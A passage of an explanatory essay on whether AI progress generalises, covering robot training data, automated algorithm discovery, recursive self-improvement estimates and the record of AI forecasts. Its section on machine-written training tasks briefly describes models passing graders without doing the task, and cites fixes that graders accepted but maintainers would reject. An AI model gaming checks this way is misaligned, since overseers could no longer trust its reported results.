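The light bulb is the most interesting case for Brooks. A person screwing one in feels whether the threads have caught, which is hard to see. Unscrewing it takes much less care. The lack of a good sense of touch in robots would explain the gap between 36% and 92%, although DeepMind didn't test that explanation. The simple grippers did well at precise insertion, so cameras can be enough when the hand is simple and the parts are visible. DeepMind announced a successor in November 2026, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls its most capable model of this type.

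### What developers still collect

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its models to other companies. The service consists largely of adding task-specific data. A customer uploads demonstrations, trains the model on them, tests it on a robot and uses the failures to decide what to record next. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that this process was much the same for all its early partners, although their problems ranged from garments that were inside out to ingredients that fell off a scoop. One partner, Almond, needed four days to get a robot to smooth the edges of metal parts. Another runs a driverless wheel loader that fills a dump truck in Utah.

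Robot tasks no longer need their own learning algorithm or network design, since one model and one training procedure can serve both a loader and a kitchen. Most still need their own data before a business can depend on them. Familiar skills carry over well to new objects and rooms, and sometimes to new robot bodies. Robots can also perform new skills when the skills are short or when a person talks the robot through them. Reliability carries over least, and Holson warns that a robot that works in a demonstration may fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data, so a task that took nine hours of demonstrations would need 90 hours for the first step and 900 for the second.

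## Could AI systems build the problem-specific parts themselves?

Nine hundred hours of robot demonstrations are expensive because people have to record them. Brooks's warning to forecasters also assumes that researchers and engineers prepare for each problem. If machines could supply the algorithm, data and structure cheaply, AI could spread to a very wide range of work even if every problem needed its own system. In the formula F + n × c, each task would still have its own cost c, but most of it would be for computing time instead of salaries. Brooks's sentence would still be true of each system, but it would no longer be a reason to expect general AI to arrive later.

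### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He starts from the fact that AI research consists of tasks that people can automate. He expects that automating them will produce a growing collection of specialised AI services, some of which develop new services. None of these services has to be a general agent. For example, a translation program may need a lot of information about the world, but not about how to build translation programs.

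Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and services as tiles that each cover part of it. Suppose a telephone company asks for a complaint sorter. One already built for an insurer may cover the job, in which case the company can use it at once. If the job falls in a gap between tiles, a slower and more expensive service trains a new sorter. If that fails, a still broader service searches through network designs, training methods and datasets. The company would notice only that some requests take longer and cost more the first time. Drexler therefore says such a collection already amounts to general artificial intelligence.

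Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for Go, faces and translation. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that he neglected foundation models, the large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks, and gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. The criticism is fair, but it only slightly weakens his argument, because an automated developer can start from a pretrained model too. Drexler's update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, covers language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. His argument now matters most for problems that general models handle badly, such as the factory's bearings.

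### Searching for algorithms

Engineers first automated the design of networks. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for others. The computer trained each proposed network on pictures and used its accuracy as the reward for the first network. It used 800 graphics processors to try 12,800 designs, all built from parts that people had selected. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that combining such parts at random worked about as well as a leading search method, so much of the networks' performance came from people's choice of parts. Also in 2019, Drexler wrote that people would have to define the range of designs to search "for some time to come".

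Co-Reyes and Miao (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for learning algorithms instead of networks. The Google Research experiment kept a population of about 300 agents, each with its own algorithm, and repeatedly made small random changes to the better algorithms. Good candidates appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 changes, or about three days of training. To save computing time, the researchers put some human-designed algorithms, such as DQN, into the first population.

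The changes language models make to programs are better than random ones. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025), a person provides a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator that scores programs. The system picks some of the better programs and uses Google's Gemini models to modify them. It then runs and scores the new versions and keeps the best ones that work. It also keeps programs of different lengths and complexity, so that the search doesn't settle too early on variations of one idea (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

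Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had improved the company's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve uses. One discovery made an important calculation 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker.

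The same search loop works for all these problems, but each needs its own evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes the user typically provides. This can be a lot of work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), AlphaEvolve automated the search, but experts using it for mathematics still spent many months working out exactly what they wanted and which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

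### A learning rule found by machine

A reinforcement learning algorithm contains a rule for changing an agent's weights based on the results of its actions. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually write this rule, often by adapting one from supervised learning that doesn't suit reinforcement learning well. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a second network supplies the rule.

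Many agents play games while the second network receives a record of each agent's actions, predictions and rewards. The second network gives each agent targets for its next actions and predictions, and the agent adjusts its weights to get closer to them. The researchers also use gradient descent to adjust the second network so that agents trained on its targets get more reward. After many rounds, they freeze the second network and use it as a learning rule for new agents.

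The rule they discovered on 57 Atari games, Disco57, scored 13.86 on those games, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average that excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. Disco57 beat the rules that people had designed. It also worked on tests that weren't used to discover it: ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels; Crafter, a survival game; and the dungeon game NetHack. A later version, Disco103, was discovered on a more varied set of environments and performed even better. Some of the same researchers had reported similar transfer in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), where a rule learned entirely in toy environments also worked on Atari games.

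The search produced one rule that suits many games, though it could have produced a separate rule for each. Disco57 is therefore better evidence that problems can share an algorithm than that machines can design specialized ones. New agents still have to train from scratch in each game, and every game in these tests provides a score.

### Building models for competitions

Kaggle, the Google platform that held the chess tournament for language models, is better known for machine learning competitions. A typical competition supplies a dataset and a measure of success, and thousands of people try to build the best model. In October 2024 OpenAI turned 75 past competitions into a benchmark called MLE-bench. For each one, an AI agent gets the description and data and has 24 hours to write code, train models and submit predictions. It wins a medal if its score would have earned one against the human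 competitors.

OpenAI's o1-preview, with a harness that let it try and revise many solutions, won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. With eight attempts at each, it won at least one medal in 34.1%. By January 2026, an agent called ML-Master 2.0 had won medals in 56.4%, also within 24 hours, according to its developers. The competitions are old and many winners have published their methods, so some of this success may come from memory, although OpenAI found no clear sign of that in its first tests.

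These agents do much of what the engineer did for the telephone company in 2017. They clean the data, choose a model, adjust its settings and check the results. A human team might need weeks for this, so building the structure for a problem of this kind now takes much less human work. But Kaggle supplies the agent with a labelled dataset and an exact measure of success. The telephone company's clerks had to label 20,000 letters before the engineer could begin, and MLE-bench doesn't test whether an agent could have managed without the clerks.

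### Writing the training tasks

Producing data is harder to automate. Mechanize, which builds training environments, describes one engineer spending a week building an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model (cited in Tom Reed, *The Goodhart Singularity*, 2026). If models could do this work, companies could afford far more environments.

They can already do it where a computer can check the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model write its own programming exercises. In one kind, it writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict this output without running anything. If a share p of its attempts succeed, it receives a reward of

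1 − p

for having written the exercise, or nothing if every attempt fails. An exercise it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75, and one it always solves earns 0. The model therefore learns to write exercises that are hard but possible, which are also the ones it learns most from. Without any exercises written by people, it got better at mathematics as well as programming.

Refunding a duplicate charge is harder to check. A model can write the copy of the billing software, the task and the grader, but the grader might check only that the customer got her money, and not whether another customer was charged for it. Developers can test a grader by checking that a correct solution passes and that doing nothing fails. They can also reward a second model for finding ways to pass without doing the task. These tests catch broken tasks and many loopholes. They are less likely to catch a grader that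 measures the wrong thing, because the model that checks it may misinterpret the task in the same way as the model that wrote it.

People miss such faults too, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. OpenAI had six engineers review each task in that audit, but a company that generates a million tasks can't do that. If it reviews only a sample, it has to accept that the model will train on some bad tasks, just as models already train on bad tasks made by people.

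### Whole research projects

AI's contribution to AI research is easiest to see in the amount of code produced. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR estimated a smaller overall gain, saying that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

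Producing eight times as much code can speed up research by much less than eight times. If writing code takes up a quarter of a research project and AI does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed, they would finish the project only 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast.

Models have had trouble with whole projects. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra drew lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they found weaknesses in both execution and taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Four attempts are a small sample, and a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto was more favourable about taste, since AI's research ideas got high ratings compared with people's. But a highly rated idea may still fail when tried.

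Results on individual parts of research are mixed too. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on problems where the aim is to optimize a number, but often fail at complex debugging. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time. Good decisions take judgement, so models have some judgement as well as engineering skill. But a project involves many such decisions, and somebody also has to decide whether the final result is worth anything.

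### Does the loop sustain itself?

If AI systems improve AI research, better systems will improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. In simplified form, their condition is

r × u × s > 1.

Here r is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They estimate it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The variable s is how many points models gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They put it at 6.5. The variable u is how much research effort grows when models gain one point on that index.

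The loop therefore sustains itself if u is more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive after a rise of about 16 points on the index, which is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6, so each round of improvement leads to another about 60% as large. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

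u could be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to engineers, while research also depends on computing power for experiments. u could also be higher, because 9% is an average over more than a year and the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. The calculation is rough, so it is useful mainly for identifying what to measure.

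An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. If two processes contributed equally to the cost of training and AI could improve only one of them, AI could at most halve the total cost, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains in tasks where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and smaller gains in designing new networks.

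*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the average number of people one patient infects. The loop can pass the threshold before anyone notices progress speeding up, and progress can be fast even if the loop never passes it. So a rapid rise in benchmark scores can't show whether the loop sustains itself.

### Can a poor learner discover a good one?

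Even a self-sustaining loop might only produce better programmers. Patel doubts that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover a general learner. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he compares the plan to use them to the joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. A million copies of a researcher that can't learn on the job may all get stuck at the same point.

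But research may need only some skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. A model that can write code, run an experiment and compare two results might contribute a great deal without being able to learn the telephone company's habits. A search process can also produce abilities that it lacks. Evolution produced people who can learn chess, although evolution itself can't, and the network behind Disco57 can't play any of the games that its agents learn.

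This is a good answer to the claim that a poor learner could never find a good learner. It is less convincing as a prediction, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think it plausible that AI researchers will advance on benchmarks but remain less effective at the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. They also say that a narrow system might find such a breakthrough by chance while searching for ways to raise its benchmark scores, and that broad abilities could then follow quickly.

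Reed doubts that automated researchers would recognise this breakthrough if they made it. They would need to test learning algorithms on a varied set of real problems to tell which is better, and for most work no such set exists. For example, the web is full of advice about negotiating but contains few complete records of negotiations and their outcomes. Reed compares training on this advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Disco57 is a counterexample if he means all learning algorithms, since its designers found a rule on one set of games and confirmed it on others. But he may well be right about the learner Patel wants, because the rule that learns new games fastest won't necessarily make the best new employee, and a company can find out whether it does only by putting it to work.

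### Who can tell success from failure?

Automation has gone furthest where a computer can score the answers. AlphaEvolve uses its evaluator, Disco57 uses the game score, and a Kaggle agent uses the competition's metric. A whole research project has no such score, so people have to judge the result. Better search doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because it also gets better at finding useless answers that score well. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench fixes that automated graders had accepted.

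Drexler proposes training models on the enormous written record of human opinions to predict what people would approve of, and having them request clarification when a prediction is uncertain. This would help with ordinary requests. For example, a model could probably predict that a customer doesn't want her refund taken from a neighbour's account. But somebody has to check the predictions against real people, and Reed argues that some preferences aren't recorded anywhere until customers face an actual choice.

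For the telephone company, the remaining cost is small. Paying clerks to label 300 letters at $2 each to test a machine-built sorter would cost $600, though that could easily be more than the cost of the sorter itself. The factory has a harder problem. If it has 100 bearings and each lasts about five years, only about 20 fail in a year. An AI system could write a thousand failure detectors in an afternoon, but the factory would still have to wait for bearings to break before it knew which detector to trust.

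## What did earlier AI predictions assume about generality?

Researchers have been forecasting general AI for nearly 70 years, and many of the dates they predicted have passed, so we can now check those forecasts. Several early forecasters saw a program succeed at one kind of problem and concluded that the same method would soon handle most others.

### The General Problem Solver

In November 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon told operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create". In the lecture, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), he and his co-author Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. They also predicted that in the "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human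 mind has been applied". They admitted that computers had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out. They expected heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search, to let computers handle the rest.

A year later they described a program of this kind in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958). The General Problem Solver, or GPS, compares the present situation with the goal and finds a difference between them. It then looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. For example, a father wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which driving would reduce. The car won't start, so his new goal is to get a working battery.

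The same loop solved the Tower of Hanoi and proved theorems in logic. By 1969 Newell and his colleague George Ernst had tried GPS on 11 kinds of task. But for each kind, a person had to write down the possible situations and actions, and a table of which actions reduce which differences. GPS's search method was general, but a good part of its skill came from these tables. AlphaEvolve's users likewise have to supply an evaluator for each problem.

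The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was more careful than Simon. He wrote in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that programs could rival people in restricted areas and that the General Problem Solver might remove some of the restrictions. Newell later focused on the inflexibility that kept these programs from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997).

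Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI predictions to their original sources, quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck on why chess mattered to early forecasters. According to them, the first AI researchers believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these principles in chess and then apply them elsewhere. They overlooked the many brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline, but it could do nothing except play chess, so the researchers were wrong to expect that a chess victory would reveal the principles of intelligence.

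### What the founders really said

In his most famous forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. This defence is only partly convincing, because comparative advantage depends on relative costs. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him because her time is worth more in court. People could likewise keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. Simon's list of the jobs people would keep was fairly accurate. It included work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, which one of Physical Intelligence's partners has only recently automated with its driverless wheel loader.

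Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that machines could already play games, learn to play games, and handle abstract problems and ordinary language. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He was extrapolating from a few abilities to nearly all of them. People more often quote a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Minsky predicts a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky denied having said this, and the article is unreliable. Its author thought that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. Minsky should therefore be judged on his 1967 forecast rather than the *Life* quotation.

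In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good instead assumed that one design would keep getting more capable as people spent more on it. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then probably produce the intelligence of a baby, and spending slightly more would produce that of a baby Newton. He guessed 1978 for all this, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

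Most researchers were less optimistic, at least by 1972. In a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that year, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

### Dreyfus and Lighthill

AI's founders believed that any success, however small, was progress along a continuous path to human-level intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the field's best-known early critic, called this the *first-step fallacy*. His brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

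The comparison doesn't show which first steps lead nowhere. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted only 12 seconds, yet it led to passenger aircraft. A critic therefore has to identify an obstacle that the next steps won't get past. Dreyfus thought the obstacle was judging what is relevant. People in everyday situations notice what matters without consulting a list of rules, whereas whoever sets a formal puzzle has already decided what matters. In the nursery school example, somebody has told the program that distance and batteries are important and left out the colour of the car. Dreyfus was less convincing about chess, where he made fun of the weak programs of 1965 but lost to a program from MIT in 1967.

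James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, identified a more technical obstacle in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. Many AI programs searched through combinations of actions, and the number of combinations grows explosively with the size of the problem. If there are ten possible actions at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 (10⁵) possible solutions, which a computer checking a million per second can get through in a tenth of a second. A 20-step problem has 10²⁰, which would take the same computer about three million years. Lighthill observed that programs avoided this explosion only when people had given them knowledge about the particular problem.

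John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He was right, but they had not solved it. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered arriving at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and wondering whether general intelligence could be far off. A few years later it was clear that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". By then the British government had used Lighthill's report to end its support for AI research at all but two universities.

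### The cost of writing knowledge down

Lighthill's observation also suggested giving programs much more knowledge about much narrower problems. An *expert system* contains hundreds or thousands of rules of the form "if this, then that", which engineers write after interviewing specialists. The computer maker Digital used one called R1 to check that customers' orders contained all the right parts. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook estimate that R1 was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which together saved about $10 million a year.

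In the early 1980s, enthusiasm about AI was mostly for useful narrow programs, and few experts were forecasting general AI. The sellers of expert systems accepted that each field needs its own knowledge, as Brooks would later say of machine learning, but they underestimated the work this would take. By 1987 R1 had about 6,200 rules, and Digital's engineers had to change roughly half of them every year as products changed. Experts also found it hard to put what they knew into words. In the formula F + n × c, an expert system had a high c, and much of that work recurred for as long as the system was in use.

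Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to deal with a related weakness of expert systems, which failed absurdly just outside their fields because they lacked common sense. His team set out to write down common sense as well, such as the fact that people have to be alive to buy things. He hoped that after about ten years Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. He was betting that a large shared effort F would eventually reduce the effort c needed for each field.

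Cyc never reached that point. By the time Lenat died in 2023, his staff had spent something like $200 million and 2,000 person-years entering around 30 million rules. The trouble was that the first ten million rules didn't make the next ten million much cheaper. The total cost alone doesn't explain the failure, since Anthropic has reportedly discussed spending five times as much on training environments in one year. Language models later learned a lot of the same common sense by pretraining on text that people had written for other reasons.

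### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Cyc came up in a long dispute on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. The economist Robin Hanson admired the project because he thought intelligence consists mostly of *content*, meaning many separate pieces of knowledge and skill. On this view, no single discovery would produce general AI. Many groups would slowly accumulate and trade content, and none would get very far ahead.

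Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the risks of advanced AI, thought that a few insights into the design of minds mattered much more than accumulated knowledge. He argued that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have been to the moon. He thought a program with the right design could acquire the knowledge for itself and then improve its own design, so one project might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours.

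Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple system had played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go than the earlier version had with it. Hanson replied that a simple method can do very well at one task, such as Go, even if general intelligence requires a great many methods. He wanted to look at the size of advances across all fields, where most are small.

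Hanson had the stronger argument in that exchange. A program can generate unlimited practice for itself in Go because the game has exact rules and a definite winner, but it can't do the same for plumbing. AlphaGo Zero showed that people didn't have to supply the content for Go, but it showed little about how many other problems were like Go.

Language models fit neither position very well. They depend on an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected, but they learn it through a single procedure, without anyone entering it piece by piece, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. So far, several companies' models have stayed close in ability, which fits Hanson's view better.

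### Ninety-five forecasts

Famous forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and selected the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each date to a single year and calculated how many years after the prediction it fell.

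More than a third of the predicted dates were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' and non-experts' forecasts looked much like each other and like forecasts that had already failed. The researchers also tested a popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die, and found no support for it.

The sample is less informative than its size suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of a group probably shared assumptions, so their forecasts are not independent. In 2012, many of the predicted dates were also still in the future, so those forecasts had not yet failed. Armstrong and Sotala compared dates, so we can't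 tell from their results how often forecasts failed because of a mistake about generality.

### Brooks marks his own work

Sceptics make forecasts too, although fewer of them give dates. On 1 January 2018, Brooks published forecasts with dates and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2018) expected "point solutions for a long, long time to come", rather than a general intelligence that could suddenly do all sorts of things.

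| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | His later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Arrived in 2023, with language models |
| A talking assistant that keeps long-term context | Laboratory: no earlier than 2023; in use: 2025 | Too optimistic, because it still lacks a proper memory |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | Laboratory: no earlier than 2025 | No plausible demonstration |
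| A robot that copes with the steps and clutter of most US homes | Laboratory: no earlier than 2026 | No demonstration |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Will take much longer |
| A driverless taxi that goes anywhere within part of a city | No earlier than 2032 | Seems to exist, but has human helpers |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks concludes that his predictions held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He has been much more accurate than the industry about robots in everyday use. He also lists 20 forecasts that company executives had made about self-driving cars as of 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

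His scoring rule is generous, however. Brooks counts a "no earlier than" prediction as accurate if the event hasn't happened when the date arrives. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2030" next to every invention would have a perfect score until one appeared. Only five of his 14 predictions about robotics and AI have a "by" date, so only those five can fail because progress is too slow. The record is therefore good evidence that he wasn't too pessimistic about robots, but weaker evidence that he knew when things would happen.

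Brooks's best-known success is his prediction of the "next big thing", for which the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) credits him. Asked whether he saw language models coming, he answers "No and yes". He was right about the period and about the key paper already existing, since *Attention Is All You Need* had come out six months before his prediction. But he did not foresee that the next big thing would be language models, and he failed to recognise them at first. In January 2023, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023), he said that people who took ChatGPT as a sign that everything had changed were "completely misjudging some new AI demo". A year later he decided that it was the next big thing.

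A strict judge might not count this prediction as a success, because it was about something beyond deep learning, and language models are a form of deep learning. But Brooks clarified the prediction within days of publishing it. When a reader called Yann commented that deep learning was not going away, Brooks replied that he meant only that AI would get a new "poster child". Language models fit that description, but predicting a new source of excitement is much less interesting than predicting a new method.

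He changed his criteria for driverless taxis more. In January 2025, Brooks (2025) admitted that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like" the one he had described, eight years earlier than he had predicted. He created a new category for it, "hemming and hawing", because people at a remote centre sometimes help the cars, and because the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. The objection is reasonable, since during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions.

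In mid-2026, Brooks changed the test for a different prediction, that such taxis would not reach 50 of the biggest US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he acknowledges relaxing the test to count services with remote helpers. The prediction still looks safe, because Waymo expects to be in only about ten cities by the end of the year. But if he applied the relaxed test to the 2032 prediction, his only remaining defense of it would be that the taxis stop in awkward places.

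Gary Marcus, another prominent sceptic, also assessed his own predictions. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025), he judged that his seven predictions about GPT-4 had largely held true for every model released in 2024. An independent assessment would be better in both cases.

### Experts who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute provides that kind of outside check. It collects forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, and later compares the forecasts with what happened. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially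 underestimating progress.

Forecasters have tended to expect too much of robots and too little of AI on mathematics and programming tests. The institute's finding does not show that experts misjudged generality, because an expert could underestimate a benchmark score and still be right about how far the skill carries over to other tasks.

### Does past failure predict future failure?

Brooks thinks the long record of failed forecasts is a good reason to dismiss the present ones. To people who say that this time is different, he answers that he has "a Second Coming to sell you". We can put a rough number on this argument with Laplace's rule of succession. If n attempts have all failed and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one succeeds is

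1 / (n + 2).

After ten failures, the chance is 1/12, or about 8%. But if the ten forecasters belonged to three groups, each with its own shared assumptions, n is closer to three and the chance is 1/5, or 20%. The record is a reason for caution, but the estimate depends heavily on how we count the failures.

The rule also assumes that the next attempt is like the earlier ones. Every technology that takes longer than people hope accumulates failed forecasts before it arrives. In 1996 someone could have pointed to almost 40 years of disappointment with chess computers, but a computer beat Kasparov in May 1997.

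A new method makes a forecast credible only if it removes what caused earlier methods to fail. Expert systems differed from GPS, but they also disappointed people. Both failed mainly because people had to write tables or rules by hand for each problem. Language models have largely removed that cause for problems that people have written about. They also reduce the need to guess how general a method is. In 1957 Simon could see only a few narrow programs and had to imagine the rest, whereas anyone can now give the same model a contract, a program and a chemistry question.

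Forecasters can still make the old mistake where nobody can run such a test. In 2016 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. He was extrapolating from reading images to a job that involves much more, and Brooks notes that we need more radiologists than ever. A prediction that models will soon take over more office work on a computer mostly extends what they already do, but a prediction that success in office work will soon lead to robots that can lift an old man out of bed is much more like the leap from chess to everything else.

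## How do forecasts of general AI depend on transfer?

Several well-known forecasts of general AI start from software, where progress is easiest to measure. To extend them to the rest of the economy, a forecaster has to assume either that the skills models learn on software carry over to other work, or that developers train the other skills separately and about as quickly. Under the second assumption, someone has to pay for the training, so the forecaster also has to estimate how many skills there are and what each one costs to train.

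### From software to other work

The usual measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best-known series is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models. It covers over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do every job. The people it times are new to each task, like new employees, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. Unlike METR's tasks, most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks.

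Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that this trend says little about when general AI will arrive. Earlier trends did not extend to new fields either. In 2013, someone with a chart of speech recognition scores might have guessed the scores for 2015 but could not have known that reading comprehension would start to improve rapidly after 2016.

METR compared several fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It took published scores on nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people need for the tasks, and for most of them fitted the curve

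P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t))).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed about 50% of the time on one-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks.

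| Field | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's driver-assistance software) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | – |

The last row is blank because longer videos were hardly more difficult for the models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR saw no clear slowdown in any field.

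Doubling times matter more than current levels. If computer use is 50 times behind programming, it needs 5.6 doublings to reach programming's current level, which takes about two years at four months per doubling. Two fields that both start at one minute need 11.2 doublings to reach 40 hours, a working week. That takes less than four years at four months per doubling, but almost 19 years at Tesla's 20 months. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether an unmeasured field, such as nursing, will improve as quickly as programming or as slowly as driving.

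METR's comparison can't settle this. Benchmarks are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train for. METR points out that these benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The similar doubling times also fit both of the forecaster's assumptions. Programming and computer use might improve together because they share skills, or because developers paid for training in both. The low scores on computer use may partly reflect one narrow weakness, since the paper on OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks, traces 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

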